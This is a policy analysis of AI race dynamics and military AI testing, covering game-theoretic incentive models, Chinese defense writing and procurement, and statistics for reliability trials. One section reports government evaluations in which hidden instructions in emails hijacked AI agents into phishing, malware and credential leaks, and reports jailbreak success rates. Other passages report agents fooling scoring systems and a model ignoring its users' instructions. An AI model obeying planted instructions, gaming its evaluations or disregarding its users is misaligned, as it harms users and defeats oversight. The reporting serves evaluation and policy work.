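*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams racing to dominate some field through AI. A team that always follows safety precautions needs *W* rounds to finish. In each round, a team can follow the precautions, at a cost, or skip them and move *s* times as fast. (Here *s* is a speed greater than 1, not a safety level as in Armstrong's model.) The teams earn a little in every round, but the first to finish wins a much larger prize, *B*, which they split if they tie. A team that always skips precautions has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. A team that skips them half the time runs half that risk.

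Han and colleagues model a population of 100 teams that meet in pairs. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more, rather than work out their best move. The researchers look at which of two strategies spreads, always being safe or always being unsafe.

When the prize *B* is large enough, the small earnings and costs hardly matter. Two safe teams each earn half the prize over *W* rounds, or *B*/(2*W*) a round, which we can take as one unit. Two unsafe teams finish *s* times sooner, so each earns *s* units a round if it avoids disaster, and *s*(1 − *p*) on average. An unsafe team competing against a safe one takes the whole prize if it avoids disaster, so it averages 2*s*(1 − *p*) units a round, and the safe team gets nothing.

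Two safe teams therefore do better than two unsafe ones when 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But safe play spreads only if it earns more than unsafe play does against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Against one safe and one unsafe opponent, safe play earns a total of 1 + 0 = 1, and unsafe play earns 2*s*(1 − *p*) + *s*(1 − *p*) = 3*s*(1 − *p*). So safe play spreads only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

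Han and colleagues call the range between these two values the dilemma zone. In it, all teams would be better off if everyone played safe, but unsafe play takes over. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the zone runs from 0.33 (1 − 1/1.5) to 0.78 (1 − 1/4.5).

| Chance of disaster | Each of two safe teams earns | Each of two unsafe teams earns | Unsafe team facing a safe one earns | What spreads |
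|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Unsafe play, which pays everyone more |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Unsafe play, though it pays everyone less |
| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Safe play |

At 60 percent, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 67 percent it becomes a trust dilemma, but unsafe play still spreads at levels up to 78 percent because a team wins nothing if it is the only careful one.

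Adding teams widens the zone. With five teams, its upper end rises to 94 percent, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. The boundaries don't change if a disaster hurts both teams. They also don't change if some teams start safe and then copy their rival's last move, because an unsafe rival is already ahead by the time these teams respond.

Copying works better in a long race, where the prize is so distant that each round's earnings matter more. In Han and colleagues' main example, with no monitoring, copying tends to hold back unsafe play once the risk passes 25 percent. But everyone would earn more from unsafe play until the risk reaches 50 percent, so between those two levels teams tend to be more cautious than is best for them.

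### Two assumptions that move the zone

The model counts earnings per round, so finishing sooner benefits everyone. This assumption fits an army with two suppliers, which gains when a working system arrives early. It doesn't fit two rival armies, which gain nothing jointly when both get a new weapon a year sooner. If earnings are counted per race instead, two unsafe teams share the same prize as two safe ones but bear an added risk, so both would be better off safe, however small the risk. The dilemma zone then runs from 0 to 67 percent, whatever the value of *s*.

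The prize is also lost when an unsafe winner suffers a disaster. If a surviving team took it instead, with *s* at 1.5 and earnings per round unchanged, two unsafe teams would do better than two safe ones until the risk of disaster reached 58 percent, and safe play would spread once the risk passed 59 percent. The dilemma would almost disappear because a safe team would profit from its rival's failures.

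### How each incentive changes the race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added two kinds of team that are always safe. One penalizes an unsafe rival by slowing it down in later rounds, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it. The other rewards a safe rival by speeding it up, such as by sharing staff or knowledge. Penalizing or rewarding a rival also slows the team that does it. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race of 100 rounds in which safe teams start at a speed of 1 and unsafe teams at 1.5.

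| Incentive | Change in the other team's speed | Cost to the giver's speed | Risk above which the giver tends to displace unsafe teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 78% |
| Moderate penalty | −0.75 | 0.75 | 67% |
| Severe penalty | −1.5 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Reward worth what it costs | +0.75 | 0.75 | 78% |
| Reward worth twice its cost | +1 | 0.5 | 67% |

A penalty can work even when it slows the team imposing it as much as it slows the unsafe team. Under the moderate penalty, the unsafe team still wins but takes twice as long, so the prize is worth half as much per round. Under the severe penalty, neither team makes any progress, so the unsafe team never gets the prize. A reward helps only if it speeds up the team receiving it more than it slows the team giving it.

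Rewards also suffer from free riding. A safe team that accepts rewards but never gives any earns more than one that gives them, so rewarders stay rare. Rewarders help mainly by displacing unsafe teams, after which ordinary safe teams replace them. A penalizing team gives up nothing as long as its rivals are safe. When Han and colleagues put both kinds in one population, the penalizers prevailed. Within the dilemma zone, penalties reduced unsafe play at least as much as rewards did, unless the reward required a large sacrifice and was very efficient, such as one that adds 3 to a team's speed for a sacrifice of 1.5.

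### How a penalty can do too much

Below the dilemma zone, a strong penalty suppresses risk-taking that would have left everyone better off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 percent, and a penalty reduces the penalizer's speed by 0.3, to 0.7, and the unsafe team's by 1, to 0.5. The penalizer then wins the race, other teams copy it, and everyone ends up earning 1 instead of 1.2. Rewards did not have this effect in the model, because unsafe teams kept their speed and still prevailed where the risk was low.

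This is why Han and colleagues consider rewards safer when the risk is unknown, as it often is with a new technology until many people use it. They suggest strong sanctions where the risk is clearly high, such as with new aircraft and medical products. For a military, over-regulation might mean putting software that sorts maintenance requests through the same trials as a missile, leaving units without a useful tool while the trials run.

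The advice guards against one mistake but not the other, which is to rely on rewards when the shortcut turns out to be dangerous. More suppliers will then take the shortcut than would under a strong penalty. A ministry may not know how likely a new system is to fail, but it usually knows how bad a failure would be. It could therefore reserve penalties for systems that can kill people and rely on rewards for the rest.

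Over-regulation is also mainly a domestic problem. It is a problem only when everyone would gain from a technology arriving earlier, and two rival militaries would not both gain from that.

### Penalizing only broken promises

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the model, in which teams decide before the race whether to promise to be safe. The promise takes effect only if both teams make it. If a team then cuts corners, the other team or an outside institution can slow it down, but neither penalizes a team that never promised.

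When the risk is low, the teams that do best refuse to promise and take their risks openly, so over-regulation does not arise. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful teams promise, keep their word and penalize partners who break theirs. They also act unsafely toward anyone who refuses to promise, so refusing brings no advantage. When the risk is high, teams act safely without any promise. The scheme produces these results without anyone having to estimate the risk first.

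Promises backed by penalties need effective enforcement. If punishing a cheat harms the punisher as much as the cheat, teams that promise falsely begin to appear. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation instead, but that would have little effect on a secret weapons program. They also assume in their model that partners always notice when a team breaks its promise.

### What people do in race games

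Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this race for money. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each player ran a company competing against one other. A safe choice moved the company one step, while an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. After five rounds, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company in front won a prize worth £2, but it could then suffer a setback that cost it all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose with the company's share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

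Players chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. At its standard settings, the evolutionary model instead predicts unsafe play 99 percent of the time at 10 percent risk, 98 percent at 60 percent risk and 2 percent at 90 percent risk (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). Fernández Domingos and Han got closer to the real choices by making the model's players copy success only weakly and experiment more often.

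Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be safer at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that a player's general appetite for risk would matter. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and the gap between it and the others may partly reflect who took part. In that group, 69 percent of players came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The differences between groups are not statistically significant in an analysis that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

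The rival's last move mattered more. The odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. Players who trailed were more likely to turn unsafe after a round in which both had been safe, but this effect is statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. It appears to reverse after rounds in which only the trailing player had been unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

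Because the response was flat between 60 and 90 percent, a ministry that threatens a larger loss may not get more care. However, the setback happened by chance and affected only winners. No player or authority could reward or penalize anyone for their conduct, so the experiment did not test the incentives in Han's models.

Language models are cheaper than human players but a poor substitute for them. Pham and colleagues had seven models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. They found eleven common patterns by grouping similar sequences of moves. People used all eleven, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used two. They also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent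 of the time but worked out how a move would affect the race only 22 percent of the time. If a ministry tested an incentive scheme on simulated players, the result could depend on which model it used.

None of these players represented a military. The closest military experiment is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which human teams handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experiment randomly varied the accuracy of an AI weapon and the training of its crew. But it studied whether a crisis would escalate, and no player had to decide whether to skip tests to field the weapon first.

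### Suppliers and rival states

To use these incentives, a government must be able to see whether the other side was careful and then speed that side up or slow it down. It can do both with a domestic supplier, because it can write access to test records into a contract and it decides who gets the next order. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2023) describes regulators and AI firms as leader and follower. The regulator sets a rule and the firms choose their best response to it, whereas rival states have no leader to set rules for them.

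Contract bonuses and certification are the familiar rewards, but earlier access to a test range for suppliers with a good safety record would be closest to the reward in Han's model, because it directly speeds up their work. The free-rider problem also goes away, because the ministry pays for the reward instead of the suppliers. Penalties can harm a ministry more than they seem to, because suspending a careless supplier makes the ministry's own forces wait longer for the system while the foreign rival carries on.

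Someone also has to check the suppliers, and *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows that paying inspectors for the wrong thing can make inspection fail. In its model, private inspectors choose whether to invest in good detection methods, and AI companies see that choice before deciding how careful to be. If the government pays inspectors only for catching unsafe companies, a good inspector deters unsafe conduct and so catches no one and earns nothing. Inspectors then stop investing, and companies become careless again. Bova and colleagues recommend paying inspectors unless they miss unsafe conduct they should have caught. To do this, the government needs enough expertise to discover what inspectors missed. It also needs the power to make companies accept inspection. A defense ministry has that power over its contractors, but nobody has it over a foreign army.

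A state can still slow a rival down, for example by restricting exports of advanced chips. But a sanction encourages care only if the rival expects relief once it becomes more careful, and a government that wants the rival to be slow regardless has little reason to offer that relief. Rewards are even harder to use, because the reward in Han's model is extra speed, which few governments would give an adversary. Han and colleagues mention the European Union and the United Nations as possible outside enforcers of promises, but neither could realistically slow an American or Chinese weapons program.

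It is also hard to see what a rival is doing. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control often fails because the access needed to prove compliance would also expose military secrets. A state may then prefer to bear the costs of an arms race. Inspection reveals the most when a technology, like military AI, has civilian and military uses that are hard to tell apart and is built into many other systems.

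### Imitation, theft and attack

Even for suppliers, Han's models simplify a great deal. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a summary of the group's work, acknowledges that it covers only the extremes of safe and unsafe development. A real contractor might test a drone's navigation thoroughly but skip its cold-weather trials. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that existing models mostly assume an arms race or a winner-takes-all contest. A supplier that can come second and still win orders has less reason to cut corners, so a modest incentive may be enough.

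The idea of 100 teams copying the most successful one also fits suppliers better than states, because contractors can see which competitors win orders. Only a few militaries build advanced AI, and secrecy keeps each from knowing how carelessness has helped or hurt the others.

The biggest omission in Han and colleagues' model is hostile interference. They note that a competitor could attack another to slow it down, for instance with a cyberattack, but in the model only safe teams interfere, and only in response to unsafe conduct. Role-playing games suggest that this is unrealistic. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players represent the American and Chinese governments and AI companies. The losing side often used military action to stop the leader from deploying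 its most powerful AI. Players reached agreements to slow down and focus on safety, but deception was common. Company players told governments that safety came first but often gave it low priority in private.

These are the recollections of three people who ran the sessions rather than measurements, and players in a game may take risks that real officials would not. Still, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that theft of AI models or the methods behind them was among the most common events in all the games. Theft weakens any reward for careful work, because a rival that steals a well-tested model benefits from the tests without spending time on them. A ministry that pays suppliers for reliability therefore has to pay for security as well.

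## Checking that militaries on both sides want reliability

In Han's models, every team wants the prize. A race to the top also requires each military to want what the prize rewards, which is equipment that keeps working when an enemy tries to break it. If Chinese commanders did not mind weapons that often fail, better-tested American ones would give them little reason to test more. Outsiders can't poll those commanders, but they can get partial answers by reading what Chinese experts publish, looking at what the armed forces ask companies to build, and testing Chinese AI models.

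### What Chinese experts write

Many of the experts who write for China's defense journals doubt that AI is ready for war. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews 130 Chinese-language articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022. It focuses on the 59 that discussed obstacles to building or fielding such AI, and records each author's concerns. People affiliated with China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wrote 20 of the 59. Engineers and researchers in the defense industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12.

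These authors describe current systems as unreliable, fragile, hard to explain and easy to fool with doctored inputs. Some fear that such systems will hit civilians or friendly forces, or start a war that nobody intended. They also argue, much as the CNAS paper *Off Target* does, that soldiers who don't trust a system will use it badly or not at all, so an unreliable weapon is also less effective. That matters for a race to the top because it gives militaries a selfish reason to want reliability, even if they have no goodwill toward the United States.

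Their complaints about data are more specific to China, which has not fought a war in over four decades and has little combat data to train its systems on. Exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy add that the armed forces still keep some of their data on paper. Others doubt that a war would solve the problem, since confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label battle data correctly.

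The authors value testing and think China does too little of it. They point out that nobody can try an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, that trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that China lacks agreed standards for them. Some want every supplier, from device makers to network companies, to test its own product before anyone connects the parts, and then want the military to test the combination. A drone would have to pass by itself and again as a member of a swarm.

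It is harder to say how common such views are. Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, and the other 71 did not. His search terms paired AI with words such as "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which probably favored authors who were already thinking about danger. He also treated recommendations as signs of weakness in the PLA, because openly criticizing it can damage a career. That is reasonable, but an engineer may also recommend new test facilities in the hope of winning the contract to build them.

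A different search of the same academic database found much less caution. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a 2024 study from Lancaster University, covers 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 whose titles contain the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military". It combines a reading of every article with a software word count. The articles "overwhelmingly" urge China to act quickly, and few express caution. Among the exceptions, Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague idea of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

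Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined. The authors treat American progress as both an example to copy and a cause for alarm. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University wrote in 2016 that with AI, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might not allow enough time.

The two studies overlap in their database and in the years they cover, so they are not independent checks on each other. They also don't really conflict. Most of the Chinese authors in Bresnick's study also believe that the United States is ahead, and they appear to favor building the new systems despite their doubts. The same community seems to think that AI is unreliable and that China must hurry to adopt it. Many Chinese authors describe their own country in terms that fit the dangerous laggard in the model by Stafford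 and colleagues.

### Leaders who press for speed

Kania compared the experts' debate with what Chinese leaders were asking for. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) drew on speeches, official documents, military writing and reports of new weapons rather than a formal sample. Xi Jinping had told the armed forces that "only the innovators win" and urged them to overtake more advanced rivals. Her earlier Hoover Institution essay quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the military's science and technology commission, calling AI a "rare strategic opportunity" for China to leapfrog ahead. It also mentions that Zhu Qichao, a professor at a PLA university, had warned of acute risks from AI's speed and potential for errors.

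Kania concluded that the PLA could rush to deploy weapons that are unsafe, untested or unreliable in real operations. But she judged it "relatively pragmatic" about the safety and reliability of new technology, and it has bases dedicated to weapons testing. She worried more about inexperience than indifference, since a force that has not fought recently may expect too much of its machines. She also thought politics could make the PLA cautious, because it answers to the Communist Party, whose leaders have long insisted on central control and may be reluctant to hand decisions to individual officers, let alone to software.

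Official rules might settle how the PLA balances these pressures, but few are public. As of 2020, the PLA had published no policy on testing and had no known counterpart to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In 2024, Bresnick noted that it still had not released official guidance on its concepts for AI-enabled warfare. The PLA may have classified rules.

Open publications can show which arguments the Chinese system tolerates and that some people within it worry about reliability, but not whether commanders listen. Bresnick cautions that many of the writers he studied have no access to secret programs, that those with access are unlikely to write about them, and that censorship and self-censorship may remove the most critical views. His sample and the Lancaster one also end in 2022, so they contain almost nothing about how the PLA regards the large language models that have spread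 since.

### What the PLA asks companies to build

Procurement notices are closer to what a military actually does. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 unclassified requests for AI-related goods and services that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find these requests in a larger set, then read many of them, concentrating on command, intelligence and targeting. Most of the requests have fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. A company can build a prototype in that time but can hardly find out how it would perform in a war.

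The deadlines do not prove that the PLA skips tests. None of the requests is for a major weapons system, and Probasco and colleagues read them as a sign of experimentation. A military could buy a hundred rough prototypes and then spend years testing the best of them. The important decisions come between prototype and deployment, and the requests do not cover that stage.

One request, for a network to link weapons with reconnaissance, does specify "low response latency, and high reliability". Probasco and colleagues also report that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps, which gives it a strong reason to want accurate advice. But if its officers are as weak as it fears, they are less likely to notice wrong advice.

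The study does not count requests by task, and the documents are no longer online, so outsiders cannot tell how many include a requirement for test data or a maximum error rate. A count of those requirements by the researchers who hold the documents would be much better evidence of what the PLA values than another survey of journals. CSET has also used 2,857 notices of AI-related defense contract awards from the same two years. Comparing the test records of winning and losing bidders would provide even better evidence, though the PLA is unlikely to publish those records.

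Findings like these also affect American behavior. Probasco and colleagues write that China's quick purchasing should give US leaders more reason to reform acquisition and experiment rapidly, while adopting AI responsibly. Another CSET study of Chinese journals advises the United States to preserve its advantages while "minimizing the impulse to race toward unpredictable, unproven weapons systems". News of American programs made Chinese authors more anxious to catch up, and officials in Washington could easily react the same way to Chinese haste.

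### How secure Chinese models are

The PLA also uses Chinese large language models, according to Probasco and colleagues, so weaknesses in commercial models may end up in military systems. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic.

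CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material an AI agent will process, such as an email or a website. It found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those based on leading US models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safeguards. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models.

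The hijacking result is more relevant to a military, because no army wants its planning software to obey instructions an enemy has planted in an email, while an army may well want a model that will help it attack. But the 12-fold ratio doesn't show how often either side's agents were hijacked. CAISI is also part of a government with a stake in the result, and its announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates".

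A newer evaluation is less one-sided. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that another Chinese company released in June 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI tried to make agents carry out four malicious tasks by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events or documents. It used the most effective of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks for each model, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, though only for one task and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones.

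GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most openly malicious requests for hacking help, even when CAISI used a jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks that did not sound malicious but involved developing working attacks on software.

GLM-5.2's results can't establish a trend, because CAISI was testing a different company's model and had changed some of its methods. They do show that Chinese AI need not be easy to hijack, and that a Chinese developer can do better without an international agreement. Z.ai had advertised the model's coding ability but published no results on hijacking or safeguards, so even if it worked on security, it was not yet using security to win customers. CAISI (2026) also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. That evaluation reported only capability and cost, so it doesn't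 show whether DeepSeek had fixed the earlier weaknesses.

A model that resists outside attack may still fail to do what its own user asks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security company Irregular. A CNAS commentary (2026) calls the safeguards of Chinese models "consistently weak", which fits DeepSeek's results better than GLM-5.2's record on hijacking. None of these tests involved a military system, and the PLA may add protections that the public versions lack.

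### Russia

Evidence on Russian attitudes is much thinner and consists mostly of official statements and single cases. The best-known case is the Uran-9, an armed ground vehicle that Russia tested in Syria. In 2018 Russian military researchers reported that it had repeatedly lost contact with its operators and could not fire accurately while moving. The army still took it into service in early 2019. Its makers may have fixed the faults by then, and the vehicle depended on remote control more than on AI. The case shows that Russian researchers were willing to report failures and that bad trials did not end the program, but not much about what Russian commanders would accept from an AI weapon today. The war in Ukraine has given them far more experience of drones in combat, and probably more reason to keep failures secret.

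### What users in the United States and allied states trust

Researchers can question American officers directly. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, ran survey experiments with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals. The experiments randomly varied the description of a weapon or an adviser to see how the officers' answers changed. The officers trusted AI weapons more when the weapons were precise, supervised by people and intended for nonlethal purposes. This suggests that reliability is one of several things that matter to them.

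However, people do not always judge reliability well. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, and this tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Whether the adviser was described as highly competent or less so also made a difference.

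That last result matters for any plan to reward reliability, because if a description alone can change how much people rely on a system, a supplier can gain trust through advertising as well as engineering. The participants were members of the public, though, and trained operators might be harder to persuade. Neither set of experiments reproduces the pressure of a race. An officer who prefers a precise weapon in a questionnaire may still accept a worse one after learning that the enemy has already fielded its own.

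### Rejecting failure or accepting it

This evidence may mean that commanders everywhere reject tools that fail. Chinese experts expect soldiers to avoid systems they distrust, the war college officers preferred precise weapons, and the US Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire after it shot down friendly aircraft. If so, a military with dependable AI has an advantage that its rivals will want to match.

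Militaries may instead put up with failure when they fear falling behind. The urgency in the Lancaster sample supports this reading, as do the Chinese leaders' calls to leapfrog. Buyers may also accept less reliable weapons because they are cheap or easy to get. Kania reported in 2020 that Chinese companies had made more than 90 percent of the world's armed drone sales, even though some of the drones had crashed. The drones cost less than American ones, and Chinese firms would sell to militaries that US firms could not or would not supply.

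The same military can both reject failure and accept it, because the evidence for each tends to describe different people at different times. Most of the evidence that militaries reject failure comes from people who use or study weapons, and the clearest case came after an accident. Most of the evidence that they accept it comes from leaders and buyers, who choose a system before they have seen it fail. A long peace widens this gap. The United States learned about Patriot's faults in two wars, while the PLA has had no comparable lesson since 1979.

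So Chinese experts probably need little persuading that reliability matters. It is harder to get leaders to give enough weight to likely failures when they decide what to field, because fear of the United States is pushing them to hurry. How sure a government needs to be that China wants reliability depends on the remedy. Rewarding its own suppliers for reliable systems makes sense even if China is indifferent, because its own forces benefit. A limit that both sides are supposed to keep, such as one that officials might negotiate in US-China talks, is riskier because it will last only if China's weapons buyers share the doubts that Chinese experts have expressed in writing.

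## Measuring security, reliability and resilience

A defense ministry can reward reliable weapons only if it can tell them from unreliable ones before a war. Two suppliers may give equally impressive demonstrations even though only one tested thoroughly, and if the ministry can't see the difference, the careful supplier gains no competitive advantage from the money it spent on testing. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the Pentagon lacked standardized, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety, although the 2026 defense authorization act now requires a common framework for assessing AI models.

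### Turning each quality into a test

Testers can run a system many times and count its failures, but deciding what counts as a failure is hard. Suppose a system classifies 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers, and is right about each vehicle 99 percent of the time. It finds 99 launchers but also flags 999 harmless trucks, so only 9 percent of its alarms are right. A system that never flagged anything would be correct 99.9 percent of the time but would find no launchers. The ministry therefore needs separate limits for missed targets and false alarms, and must state the terrain, weather and mix of vehicles to which those limits apply.

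In security tests, testers act as an opponent. They jam radio and satellite signals, put out decoys or doctor the images, and measure how far performance drops. To test resistance to tampering, they plant a change in the training data or the model's files and see whether the supplier's checks detect it. The results depend on how skilled the attackers are and how long they have. A system that withstands an afternoon of attacks may still fail within a month, so the effort needed to break it is often a better measure than a failure rate.

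Resilience is mostly a matter of time. Engineers call the share of time that a system is working its availability:

availability = average time between failures / (average time between failures + average time to recover).

A system that fails every 100 hours and restarts in one minute is available 99.98 percent of the time. One that fails every 1,000 hours but takes ten hours to repair is available only 99 percent of the time, despite being ten times as reliable. The availability formula assumes that failures are random, but an enemy who can cause a crash will choose the worst moment.

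Testers also need to know what a system does when its data links fail. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado was working alone. A system that loses its links might stop, return to base, hand control to a nearby operator or carry on alone. The ministry has to choose the right response in advance. Testers can then cut the link without warning and check whether the system responds that way.

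### How many trials proof requires

Suppose a ministry will accept no more than one failure in 1,000 uses. If a system's true failure rate is *p*, and one trial's result has no bearing on the next, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.001, this chance falls to 5 percent at

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

If a system completes about 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. "95 percent confidence" means that a system with a failure rate at or above that limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of such a clean run. Dividing 3 by the failure-rate limit gives the approximate number of failure-free trials needed. If one failure occurs, testers need more trials to reach the same conclusion.

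| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

A good system can easily fail this test. One that fails once in 2,000 uses is twice as reliable as the ministry requires, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 28,000. A ministry that wants suppliers to compete on reliability may do better to run longer tests and allow a few failures, so that a good system usually passes.

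The ministry also has to count every attempt, because suppliers can easily cheat the test if they can retake it quietly. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 passes 5 percent of the time, so a supplier that makes ten fresh attempts has a 40 percent chance of passing at least once.

Ranking two suppliers can take far fewer trials than proving that either is safe. If one system fails 2 percent of the time and another 10 percent, 100 trials of each will rank them correctly about 99 percent of the time. Commercial AI agents currently differ by even more. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the safety company Gray Swan ran each agent through 25 scenarios and counted how often it fooled the scoring system instead of doing the job. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. A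 buyer could choose between them on that evidence, but even 0.8 percent is eight times the limit in the example above. When all the bidders have low failure rates, ranking them also takes thousands of trials.

### When the conditions or the software change

The 3,000 trials measure reliability only in the conditions tested. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 uses in clear conditions and once in five under jamming. If testers never jam it, it has a 74 percent chance of passing the test. If the enemy then jams one engagement in ten, the system fails about 2 percent of the time, twenty times the limit. The enemy can also jam more often once it sees that jamming works.

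Testing every combination of conditions separately soon becomes impractical. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and three levels of jamming make 36 combinations, which would require about 108,000 trials without a failure. Testers therefore have to choose which combinations matter most, and their choice can make the system worse in the conditions they leave out. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* describes a system whose developers train it on many landscapes but check it only in temperate Europe. As they adjust the system to do better in those checks, it can get worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical landscapes.

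Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but those trials are not always independent. If testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the system nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario, they have 3,000 results but little more than 30 pieces of evidence. Thirty independent trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent.

An update can make the evidence out of date even if the battlefield stays the same. At ten minutes a trial, 2,995 trials take three weeks of continuous running on one test rig, so a supplier that changes its model every two weeks will always replace a version before finishing its tests. The US Navy has already shown that it can update combat software during a deployment (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025, *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*). With ordinary software, engineers can often trace which functions a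 change affects and retest only those. A neural network's behavior depends on all its parameters together, so retraining it to fix one mistake may introduce others elsewhere.

Freezing the software until testers finish would delay urgent fixes. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day too late, and more testing would have delayed it further. A reasonable compromise is to rerun a short, fixed set of trials after every update and repeat the full test if any result gets worse. That would catch many new faults, though it can't establish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

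### Wallin's study of Pentagon testing

In CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), defense researcher Josh Wallin looked at how the Pentagon could better test AI and autonomous systems. Wallin points out that testers can't score a system on a Pentagon principle for responsible AI, such as "equitability", until someone turns it into a performance measure. He also warns that a system with good technical scores may still perform badly in operations. For example, a classifier can be accurate on individual pictures but too slow for a crew that has to find a launcher before it moves. He therefore wants program offices, testers and operators to keep revising their measures together as a system develops.

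That advice makes sense for a single program but is awkward for a competition. Suppliers need to know what they will be scored on, and a ministry can't tell whether this year's systems are better than last year's if the measures have changed. Keeping a few measures fixed for several years and revising the others would still allow some comparison.

Testers may also not know that a system uses AI. Wallin calls this "hidden AI" and recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use techniques that are hard to test. He would identify those parts by their characteristics instead of relying on a broad definition of AI or on suppliers' own labels. Suppliers have an incentive to call their products ordinary software if doing so lets them avoid extra tests.

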